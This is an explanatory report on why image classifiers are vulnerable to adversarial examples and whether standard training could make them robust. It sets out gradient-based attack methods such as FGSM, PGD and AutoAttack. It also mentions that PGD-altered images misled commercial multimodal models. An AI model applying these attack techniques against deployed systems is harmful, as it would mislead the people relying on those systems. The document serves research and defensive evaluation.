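# Does adversarial robustness emerge from standard training? The feature-based case for pessimism, and the replies

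## Adversarial examples and what it would mean for robustness to emerge

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly, within a set limit, so that the classifier mislabels it. Almost all classifiers trained in the ordinary way are vulnerable to such changes, however well they do on unaltered pictures. Researchers disagree about the cause of this vulnerability, and therefore about whether better ordinary training will remove it.

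Most classifiers today are neural networks. A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour of each pixel. The network multiplies and adds these numbers through many layers, using a large set of adjustable weights, to compute a score for every label, then picks the label with the highest score. This research often uses three collections of labelled pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs of many kinds of object).

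Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a wrong label of their choosing, and found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one figure, the network labeled a whole row of ordinary photographs "ostrich" after changes a viewer can hardly see.

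Random noise strong enough to make MNIST digits hardly readable still left 51% of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes about a sixteenth of that size left none, so bad luck with noise could not explain the errors. Many images altered to fool one network also fooled another that Szegedy and colleagues had trained separately, even when it was trained on different pictures.

### Two loss functions

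Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is on a given picture, known as the loss. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. Standard training looks for weights that make the average loss small:

E [ L(θ, x, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is all the weights, and L is the loss. E is the average over pictures and labels drawn from the data source, though in practice the average is taken over a training set. The training program computes the gradient, which shows for each weight whether raising it would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats both steps many thousands of times.

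Nothing in this formula refers to an attacker. The adversarial loss, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their approach, adds one:

E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is a change to the picture, a list of numbers the same length as the picture, and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker chooses a separate change for each picture, with full knowledge of the weights. The attacker can always leave the picture unchanged, so the adversarial loss is never lower than the standard loss, and it can be far higher.

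The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), limits the size of the changes in the set Δ. Researchers usually measure that size in one of two ways. Under the l-infinity norm, every number in the picture may change, but none by more than ε. Under the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed ε. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The usual budgets for it are 8/255, or about 0.031, under l-infinity and 0.5 under l2. Changing one number by 0.5 stays within the l2 budget but far exceeds the l-infinity budget, while changing every number by 8/255 stays within the l-infinity budget but has an l2 norm of about 1.7, more than three times the l2 budget.

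These limits are conventions. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that attacks at 8/255 are unrealistically strong because even simple detectors can spot the altered images. That is a fair objection when defending a real system, but it matters less to this dispute, which is about why the classifier's prediction changes when people still see the same object.

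### Why tiny changes add up

The simplest classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products to get a score: w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ. A positive score means one label and a negative score means the other. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this case to show that even a classifier this simple can be vulnerable to adversarial examples.

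If an attacker adds δ to the input, the score changes by w·δ. The attacker gets the largest increase within an l-infinity budget of ε by raising every input with a positive weight by ε and lowering every input with a negative weight by ε. Each input then contributes ε times the size of its weight, so the total shift is ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|). With weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 and a budget of 0.1, the shift is 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.35.

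A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers. If the weights on them have an average size of 0.01, their sizes add up to 30.72, and changing each number by up to 8/255 can move the score by about 0.96. That can take a picture from a score of −0.5 to +0.46, across the decision boundary, though no number has moved by more than about 3% of its range. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. If all the weights are equally large, adding or subtracting 8/255 at random typically moves the score by about 0.017, some 55 times less. This is why a network can classify a picture correctly under heavy random noise and still fail when a faint adversarial pattern is added.

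Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With a budget ε of 0.25, they raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. People can still read digits changed this much easily, because the originals are nearly pure black and white. For deep networks they proposed the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. A budget of 0.007 was enough to change the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, gave to a photograph. They argued that networks are vulnerable because their designers make them nearly linear so that they are easier to train.

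This is an incomplete account of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are markedly less linear along the attack direction than along random ones, the reverse of what the argument assumes. Mądry and colleagues also found successful attacks that pointed partly against the initial gradient. The arithmetic still shows how changes too small to notice can add up to a large effect, but it does not explain why training produces weights that make the effect so large.

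### Measuring robust accuracy

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it by attacking the network. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which works as follows for an l-infinity budget.

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each number in the picture, this shows whether raising it would raise the loss.
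3. Move every number by a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Put any number that has gone beyond the budget back at the limit, and do the same for any that has left the valid range. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check the label.

Suppose a pixel value starts at 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. Four steps upward take it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108. Under an l2 budget, the projection instead scales down the change to the whole image until its length is within the budget.

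Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still gets right after an attack has altered them. The measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may exist. One CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues tested got 87.3% of unaltered pictures right, 56.1% after the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty.

That network had gone through adversarial training, which tries to minimise the adversarial loss directly. The training program takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on them against the current weights, and updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered versions. Because the weights change with each update, the program has to find new alterations for every batch. With seven PGD steps, each update takes about eight gradient computations, compared with one in standard training.

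Without adversarial training, accuracy drops sharply under attack. An MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained in the standard way fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a single-step attack. A face classifier in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) fell from 95.8% to zero. In a broad comparison of image models, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that a strong attack left nearly all of those without adversarial training below 10%. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran plain PGD against publicly available image models, and the altered pictures also misled large commercial systems that take both images and text, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers could not inspect.

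Many reports of robust models have been wrong, usually because the attack used to test them was weak. PGD follows the gradient, so anything that spoils the gradient makes a model look robust without making it robust. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Some of these defences used operations with no usable gradient, some added randomness, and some ran so many rounds of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

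It can happen by accident too. If a network's scores are very large, the probability of the correct label rounds to exactly 1, the gradient rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini described a published defence whose accuracy went up when its creators attacked it. Carlini changed one character in the code, reversing the direction of the search, and accuracy dropped from 92% to 5%.

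AutoAttack is a response to this record. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks that need no tuning by hand:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size as it goes;
- the same method with a different loss, one that stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant, so that large scores cannot hide the gradient;
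- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the network's outputs and no gradients.

Under AutoAttack, a picture counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Using varied attacks matters because a defence can withstand one and fail against another. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.5% accuracy under the first attack and none under the second. When Croce and Hein retested 49 published models, robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but one, and by more than ten percentage points for 13. The correction is modest when the gradient isn't obscured. For one robust ImageNet model in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy was 56.1% under 100 steps of PGD and 53.6% under AutoAttack.

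Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a minimum test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences that had already been tested with tailored attacks, and concluded that tailoring attacks cannot be fully automated. RobustBench, the public leaderboard introduced by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), therefore runs AutoAttack by default but also accepts results from tailored attacks. In April 2026 its top CIFAR-10 entry, adversarially trained with 300 million additional synthetic images, had 93.7% standard accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255.

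### What counts as emergence

In this report, robustness emerges if standard training produces it without an attacker in the objective. The training can use a network of any size or architecture and any data, except a dataset made with the help of an adversarially trained model, because adversarial attacks would then have shaped the data. Resistance to noise, fog or blur is a separate property.

The definition is only as reliable as the attack used to measure robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks with standard training resisted one-step attacks better, which a reader could mistake for early signs of emergence.

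*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, by Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), presents a harder case. Their network has units that behave like coupled oscillators. It first learns to predict one altered view of a picture from another, using random, non-adversarial alterations, and then trains on labels in the ordinary way. They report 76.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 against a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, compared with 0.3% for an ordinary network. If this result holds up, robustness has emerged, and at a level above the top of the leaderboard.

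There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Images altered to fool a different network lowered the accuracy further, to 70.6%. An attacker who can see the weights should do at least as well as one who cannot, and Athalye and colleagues list the opposite result as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. The network is also randomised and iterative, two traits they had linked to such gradients. Other checks were more reassuring, since PGD grew stronger with more steps, as it should, and Square Attack did less damage than the attacks that use gradients. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that even a model with none of the listed signs may have obfuscated gradients, and Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may lower their figure.

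One might expect enough data and ordinary training to produce robust models eventually. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, call this the natural expectation, and reject it. Three positions divide the field:

- **The feature account** holds that adversarial examples exist largely because models use non-robust features, patterns that really are in the data and predict the label but that an attacker can flip, so better standard training gives no reason to expect robustness.
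- **The defect account** holds that they come from flaws in the fitted model, such as overfitting or interference between the things it represents, so a better model could lose them.
- **The capability view** holds that models will become robust as they grow more capable and general, without any training aimed at robustness.

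## The argument that standard training selects non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) is the fullest statement of the feature account. It starts from the premise that standard training scores a classifier only on whether it is right and how confident it is, so a faint texture that predicts "cat" counts as much as a pair of ears if it predicts equally well.

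### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues consider a task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. This could be the brightness of one pixel, a measure of how furry the picture looks, or the output of a unit deep inside a network. They shift and scale each feature so that its average over the data is 0 and its variance is 1, which makes features comparable.

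A feature is **ρ-useful**, for some ρ above zero, if

E [ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

The product y · f(x) is positive when the sign of the feature matches the label, so its average measures how well the feature predicts the label. A feature unrelated to the label has an average of 0. If the average is negative, −f is useful instead.

A useful feature is **γ-robustly useful**, for some γ above zero, if

E [ min over δ in Δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

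A feature is robust if it still agrees with the label on average after an attacker makes, for each picture, the permitted change that most weakens that agreement.

A **useful, non-robust feature** is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above zero, but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ of zero or more. The attacker can push its average agreement with the label below zero, so that it points to the wrong label. The definition depends on the set Δ, so a feature can be robust at one perturbation budget and non-robust at a larger one. Whether people can see or name the feature does not matter.

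For features that are weighted sums of the inputs, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out the minimum exactly. If the feature is a·x divided by its standard deviation s, then

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε · ‖a‖* / s

‖a‖* is the sum of the absolute values of the weights under an l-infinity budget and the length of the weight vector under an l2 budget. A feature is therefore fragile when its weights are large compared with how much the feature varies across the data.

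Goh used this formula to look for useful, non-robust features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. The candidates were the main directions in which the pictures vary. Fine-grained patterns were both less useful and less robust than coarse ones, and no single direction was both useful and non-robust. However, Goh could make such a feature by adding together many non-robust directions that were nearly useless on their own.

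### The argument, and what it needs to become a forecast

The feature account's argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The data contain useful non-robust features.
2. The standard loss depends on how useful a feature is, and not on how robust it is.
3. Training finds useful non-robust features and gives them weight in the classifier's decisions.
4. Therefore an attacker who flips those features can make the classifier fail.

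The evidence that real data contain useful non-robust features comes from experiments. Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images altered and relabelled so that only non-robust features matched the new labels, and these networks still did well on ordinary test images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the same method to five collections of medical images.

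The claim about the loss follows from its formula. Ilyas and colleagues treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features, with a weight w for each feature and a constant b, that predicts the sign of the total. The simplest loss for such a classifier is

− E [ y · (b + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + …) ]

Raising the weight on a feature by one unit lowers this loss by exactly that feature's usefulness, regardless of its robustness. Cross-entropy is a little different because it flattens out once a classifier is confident and correct, so an extra feature then lowers it very little. The simple formula therefore does not determine what training does when robust features alone are nearly sufficient.

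The claim that training uses these features does not follow from the other two. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), their reply to critics, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept that a model need not learn a feature just because the data contain it. Perhaps only some architectures can learn the features that cause adversarial examples.

The conclusion is also narrower than the title "Not Bugs" suggests, because it identifies one sufficient cause of vulnerability and does not rule out others. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) adopts the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues but points out that their theory does not cover adversarial examples that do not directly use non-robust features. It calls these examples "adversarial bugs".

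The argument so far explains why today's classifiers are vulnerable. To predict that future classifiers will be vulnerable too, we must also assume that more data, larger networks and more skilful training won't change this. There is a good case for that assumption. If the faint patterns are part of the data source, collecting more data makes them easier to find. A larger network can represent more of them. Better optimisation lowers the same loss, which still doesn't measure performance under attack. On this view, ordinary progress makes non-robust features easier to learn and does nothing to discourage classifiers from using them.

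Tsipras and colleagues drew this forecast from their own analysis, writing that "robustness is unlikely to arise as a consequence of standard training." Ilyas and colleagues went further and wrote that the mere existence of useful non-robust features is enough to keep models vulnerable, unless training explicitly discourages them from using those features. This does not follow, since they also accept that a model need not learn the features. The forecast requires future models to keep using them, which their existence alone does not guarantee.

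*Natural Jammers* (2026) cites a 2023 argument by Li and colleagues that non-robust features are shortcuts that help only under supervised objectives, where a network learns from labels. If so, a network that learned mainly in another way might rely on them less, even without adversarial training.

### A model in which high accuracy rules out robustness

Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which every step of the argument can be proved. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

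- x₁ equals y with probability p, and −y otherwise;
- x₂, …, x_{d+1} are independent random numbers, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1.

Suppose d = 10,000, η = 0.04 and p = 0.95. A single weak feature has a mean of 0.04 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1, so its sign matches the label 51.6% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features leaves the mean at 0.04 but shrinks the standard deviation to 1/√10,000 = 0.01. The mean is then four standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.997% of the time.

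An attacker with an l-infinity budget of ε = 0.08, which is 2η, can move every weak feature by 0.08 towards the wrong label. This shift is less than a tenth of each feature's standard deviation, but it moves the mean of their average from 0.04 on the correct side to 0.04 on the wrong side, and the classifier's accuracy falls to about 0.003%. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.08 cannot alter its sign.

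The definitions of Ilyas and colleagues can be applied to the same numbers:

| Feature | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak feature | 0.04 | −0.04 | 51.6% | 48.4% |
| Average of all weak features | 0.97 | −0.97 | 99.997% | 0.003% |
| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.82 | 95% | 95% |

The average is both the most useful and the most fragile feature in the table. A training procedure that optimizes only for usefulness will favor it.

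Could a cleverer classifier combine the features so as to be both accurate and robust? Theorem 2.1 rules this out. Any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

p / (1 − p) · δ

against an l-infinity attacker with a budget of at least 2η. With p = 0.95 the factor is 19, so a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate can reach at most 76%.

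The reason is that the strong feature and the weak features sometimes point to different labels. In unaltered data, these conflicts make up about 5% of inputs, and the weak features are nearly always right. After the attack, they make up about 95% of inputs, and the strong feature is right. The classifier cannot distinguish the two situations, because the attacker has given the weak features exactly the distribution they have under the other label.

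Suppose the classifier follows the strong feature in a share q of the conflicts. Its standard accuracy is then 100% − 5% × q, and its robust accuracy is 95% × q. With q = 0.2, standard accuracy is 99% and robust accuracy is 19%. With q = 0.8, they are 96% and 76%. With q = 1, the classifier relies on the strong feature alone and both are 95%, so the bound cannot be tightened.

Unlike Theorem 2.1, which concerns the classifiers that are possible, Theorem 2.2 concerns the one that training reaches. Tsipras and colleagues analysed a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose loss is zero when the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and otherwise grows with the shortfall. They assumed that η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975, and fixed the length of the weight vector at 1.

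1. The weak features are interchangeable, so the best classifier gives them all the same weight. They can then be replaced by their sum divided by √d. With η = 4/√d, this combined feature has mean 4y and variance 1.
2. The classifier now has only two weights to choose, one for the strong feature and one for the combined feature.
3. Suppose the weight on the combined feature is below 1/√2, or about 0.71. When the strong feature is wrong, the combined feature too often fails to outweigh it, and the average loss is above 0.016 × (1 − p). With p = 0.95 that is 0.0008.
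4. A classifier that ignores the strong feature altogether has an average loss below 0.0004. The best classifier must therefore give the combined feature a weight of at least 0.71.
5. At that weight, the combined feature decides the answer in at least 99% of cases. An attacker who reverses it leaves the classifier less than 1% accurate.

Minimising the adversarial loss has the opposite result. Under attack, a weak feature contributes η − ε on average in the direction of the label. This is negative here, so any weight on a weak feature raises the loss. Adversarial training therefore sets the weak features' weights to zero and keeps the strong feature, which gives an accuracy of p against any budget below 1.

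Both losses in the theorem are averages over the entire data distribution, as if the training set were infinite, so overfitting cannot explain the result. Poor optimisation cannot explain it either, because the classifier has the lowest loss it can achieve. More data and better training therefore cannot help in this task, which is the best support the theory offers for the forecast.

The model also explains why adversarial examples often transfer from one network to another. The attacker subtracts 0.08y from every weak feature without looking at the classifier, so the same change defeats every classifier that has learned to use those features, including ones trained on different samples. Ilyas and colleagues explain transfer between real networks the same way.

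Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the pattern in real data, training linear classifiers to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. A pixel should help against an l-infinity attacker with a budget of ε only if its correlation with the label is at least about ε. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels with very weak correlations, while the adversarially trained one gave none to pixels below a threshold. With a budget of 0.2, robust accuracy was about 15% for the standard classifier and 75% for the adversarially trained one. But they noted that weak correlations in a finite training set can arise from noise, and that a standard classifier will use those too. Some of the weight it gives to weakly correlated pixels may therefore reflect overfitting, as the defect account would predict.

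*Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) reaches a related result for a different family of models, in which the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes entirely from the non-robust features and disappears without them. How far these results apply to photographs depends on how well the robust features predict the label. If p were 0.999, the factor in the bound would be 999, and the bound would not limit the robustness of a 99% accurate classifier.

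### Why training might prefer many faint signals

In the Tsipras model, a classifier has to use the weak features to get the lowest loss. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, studied a task in which a network can reach almost zero loss using only robust features or only non-robust ones. Each picture consists of patches. A few contain a strong, robust feature of the class, such as a cat's ear, and many contain a weak, non-robust one, such as a trace of fur texture that looks like noise to a person.

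Li and Li proved that standard training of a two-layer network leads to a non-robust solution. Early in training, the network's response to a feature grows at a rate proportional to the sum of the feature's strengths in each patch, each raised to a power. In their simulation, the power was 3, the robust feature had strength 2 in one patch, and the non-robust feature had strength 1 in fifteen patches. The sums are 2³ = 8 for the robust feature and 15 × 1³ = 15 for the non-robust one. Growth also speeds up as the response gets larger, so an early lead widens. Once the network classifies the training pictures correctly, the loss is close to zero and learning nearly stops, leaving the robust feature mostly unlearned.

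Under adversarial training, the network in the simulation also started with the non-robust feature. But the attack could erase that feature, so its growth stalled. After about 150 rounds of training, the robust feature began to take over.

These results support the premise that training uses non-robust features even where it does not have to, but the theorem assumes that those features have the larger sum. By the same arithmetic, a robust feature of strength 3 would have a sum of 27 and would grow faster than the non-robust one. Whether the assumption holds for photographs is an empirical question. Li and Li found the predicted pattern in networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of photographed house numbers, though their proof covers only two-layer networks and a one-step attack. They also cite a simpler setting, a linear classifier on Gaussian clusters, in which standard training converges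 toward the same solution as adversarial training under l2 attacks and is already robust.

*Feature Purification* (2020) has a similar proof for another artificial task. In that task, a two-layer network trained on unaltered data learns features that generalise well but are non-robust, so a shortage of training samples cannot be the cause of the non-robustness.

### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two distances

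Ilyas and colleagues gave their own theoretical model, which also contains both robust and non-robust features, but in which vulnerability comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. Each label's data points follow a Gaussian distribution. The two distributions have opposite means, μ and −μ, and the same covariance matrix Σ. The learner estimates μ and Σ from the data and assigns a new point x to whichever label makes it more probable. This means taking the sign of x·(Σ⁻¹μ), so directions in which each label's points vary little get large weights.

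Σ also defines the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a step relative to the spread of the data in that direction. The attacker's budget instead limits the step's ordinary length. A step can therefore be short by the attacker's measure but long by the classifier's, and Ilyas and colleagues identify non-robust features with the directions where this happens.

Suppose, for example, that the data have two coordinates. The first has mean +1 or −1, depending on the label, and standard deviation 1. The second has mean +0.1 or −0.1 and standard deviation 0.05. The second predicts the label better, because its means are two standard deviations from zero, while the first's are only one. The learned weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can change the input by up to 0.2 in l2 norm puts nearly all of the change into the second coordinate,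 where 0.2 is four standard deviations, and accuracy drops to 9%.

Theorem 1 gives the general form. If the attacker pays a price C for the size of the change, the attack raises the average loss by

tr[ (I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)² ] − d

Here d is the number of dimensions, I is the identity matrix, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. For a given total variance, the loss increases least when the cloud is equally wide in every direction, so that the two distances agree up to scale. In two dimensions with C = 4, variances of 1 and 1 increase the loss by 1.56, while variances of 1.5 and 0.5 increase it by 3.44. The formula does not contain μ. It measures how sensitive the model's probabilities are, and this loss can rise without the label being wrong.

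Theorem 2 describes what happens when the learner minimises the loss under attack, for small enough budgets. It still learns the true centres, but it behaves as if the clouds were wider than they are. A direction with true variance v gets the variance

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

where λ becomes smaller as the budget grows. With λ = 10, the variances in the example change from 1 and 0.0025 to about 1.19 and 0.117. Both weights are then about 0.85. The classifier is right 86% of the time on unaltered data and 79% of the time under the same attack.

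More data would only improve the standard learner's estimate of Σ, and Σ is the source of the problem. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are a human phenomenon, because people choose the distance that makes some features count as non-robust. In their view, robust training adds a human preference about which features to use, which the data do not supply. Someone who accepts the model would therefore expect robustness only from training that includes such a preference in some form.

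### World 1 and World 2

Ilyas and colleagues described two possible worlds. In World 1, adversarial examples exploit directions that have nothing to do with the correct label. The classifier has put a large weight on some quantity that does not help with natural pictures, and an attacker can change its answer by nudging that quantity. In World 2, they exploit directions that help the classifier label natural pictures correctly. The change that makes the network label a dog as a cat contains real evidence of cats, though people cannot see it.

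Engstrom and colleagues explain that World 1 would be good news, since robustness might only require better models with fewer bugs, for example by reducing overfitting. In World 2, a model with no bugs would still be vulnerable, so developers would also have to make sure it learned the right features.

In World 1, a network trained only on adversarial examples with the attacker's labels would learn a meaningless quantity and do badly on ordinary pictures. In World 2 it would learn something that works on those pictures, which is what the relabelling experiments found.

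The two worlds are not mutually exclusive, however. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples of the World 1 kind for ordinary CIFAR-10 networks and concluded that both worlds are real. Engstrom and colleagues agreed, but replied that the forecast still holds. If some adversarial examples come from useful features, fixing every bug will not remove them. The reply is sound, but it does not settle how much vulnerability would remain, which could range from a few rare weaknesses to almost no robust accuracy.

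World 1 is also less hopeful than it first appears. Engstrom and colleagues count both overfitting and the effects of high-dimensional inputs as "bugs", and more data can reduce overfitting but doesn't lower the dimension of the inputs.

### Do the definitions pick out anything real?

Nakkiran refused to use Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a non-robust feature, calling it "vacuous" for two reasons. Every data source has non-robust features under this definition, so we learn nothing about the data by finding them. And every robust feature has a non-robust twin that agrees with it on all the data. For a robust feature f, the twin equals f on every picture the data source can produce and −f on all others. The twin is exactly as useful as f, but an attacker who changes a few pixels will almost always produce a picture that the source never would, and the twin then points to the wrong label.

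If the objection is right, the premise that the data contain useful non-robust features is true but trivial. The argument then depends on which functions networks learn, and that is partly a fact about networks. A model that had learned such a twin would be defective in exactly the defect account's sense, yet under the definition it would still be using a feature of the data.

Goh found a related flaw in the definition. It can class a feature as useful and non-robust when that feature only mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. Goh called such features "contaminated". Suppose x₁ is the strong feature from the Tsipras model, with usefulness 0.90, and u is random noise unrelated to the label, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The feature 0.8 · x₁ + 0.6 · (u/0.01) has a variance of 1 and a usefulness of 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.72. An attacker with a budget of 0.08 can shift the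 noise term by 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, which lowers the robust usefulness to about −4.1. The definition therefore classes the mixture as useful and non-robust, although only its robust part, x₁, carries information about the label.

Goh contrasted these contaminated features with "ensembles" of many faint signals, like the average in the Tsipras model, which are closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The difference matters for the forecast because a better model could drop the noise from a contaminated feature without losing accuracy, but it would lose real information if it dropped an ensemble.

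Ilyas and colleagues conceded that their definitions allow contaminated features, but argued that their experiments rule out such features as the explanation. In one version of the relabelling experiment, they altered each picture so that a network classified it as the class after its true one, and relabelled it to match. If the network had been using contaminated features, the attack would have flipped only their useless part, and the robust part would still have indicated the original class. New networks trained on these pictures would then have learned to pair the robust part with the wrong label, and would have failed on the ordinary test set. In fact, the new networks did much better than chance. Goh accepted that the experiment separates the two kinds of feature, and found this surprising.

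The same reasoning counts against Nakkiran's twins as an account of real networks. On the altered pictures, a twin has the same values as a simple reversal of the robust feature. A new network would have no evident reason to learn the twin rather than the reversal, and the reversal gives wrong answers on ordinary pictures. So, as Engstrom and colleagues say in their reply, the experiments support a stronger claim than the definitions can express. The feature account therefore depends on those experiments, and the formal framework cannot support it if they turn out to have another explanation.

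Later work describes non-robust features in more detail but does not supply the missing definition. According to *Natural Jammers*, Kim and colleagues showed in 2021 that only a subset of non-robust features drives adversarial predictions. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that non-robust features are not solely statistical quirks of a dataset, but typically respond to small patterns entangled with larger, robust ones that people can interpret. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) needed data in which the identity of every feature was known, so it used a few strong robust features and many weak non-robust ones, a setup it calls "necessarily an approximation".

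## Experiments that separate robust from non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues separated the two kinds of features by changing the training data, because nobody can list a network's features and sort them by robustness. They built training sets in which, as far as possible, only robust or only non-robust features predicted the label. They then trained new networks on these sets in the standard way and tested them on ordinary images.

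### Learning from wrong labels

The first set consists of adversarial examples that carry the attacker's label. For CIFAR-10, the procedure was this:

1. Train a network on the ordinary training set in the standard way. They used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture.
3. Run 100 steps of PGD, with an l2 budget of 0.5, to make the network classify the picture as the target.
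4. Replace the correct label with the target.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and their new labels.
6. Test it on the ordinary test set, with the correct labels.

To a person, the labels in this training set look wrong. For example, a dog labelled "frog" still looks like a dog. If World 1 were the full explanation, the new network would do no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time with ten classes.

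Ilyas and colleagues chose the targets in two ways. In the random version, any picture can get any label. In the fixed version, every picture gets the label of the next class in the list, so all dogs become "frog" and all cats become "deer". Both versions taught the new networks a good deal about ordinary pictures, and two later papers, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, repeated the result on CIFAR-10 with lower scores:

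| Training set | Ilyas and colleagues | *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* | *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 62.0% | 46.8% |
| Relabelled, fixed targets | 43.7% | 33.4% | 21.9% |

On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes of animal, Ilyas and colleagues got 87.9% accuracy with random targets and 64.4% with fixed ones, compared with 96.6% with ordinary data. The CIFAR-10 networks also did well on a newly collected test set (55% and 44%), so the scores do not come from tuning to one set of test images.

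The fixed-target version produces lower scores but stronger evidence. With random targets, the visible content of a picture is unrelated to its new label, so a network has little to learn except the faint alterations. With fixed targets, a network could fit the training set perfectly by recognising the objects and shifting each label by one. That network would get almost every ordinary test picture wrong, so a network that does well on the test must be following the faint alterations.

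Ilyas and colleagues tested how much the network relied on the faint patterns and how much on the visible objects. On a test set with every label shifted by one, it scored 16.2%, compared with 43.7% on the correct labels. They then rebuilt the fixed-target set using an adversarially trained network in step 1, so that the alterations no longer contained strong non-robust features of the target. This reversed the result, with the new network scoring 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. So the effect requires alterations made with a network that uses non-robust features, and the relabelling procedure does not produce it alone.

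These results are good evidence for two premises of the feature account, that useful non-robust features exist in the data and that standard training picks them up even when robust features would be enough. They are weaker evidence of how heavily ordinary networks rely on non-robust features. PGD altered every picture in the relabelled set until the first network strongly favoured the target, so the faint patterns there are probably more consistent than in unaltered photographs. The spread between 43.7% and 21.9% also shows that the balance between faint and visible patterns depends on training details.

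### Leaked robust features and copied networks

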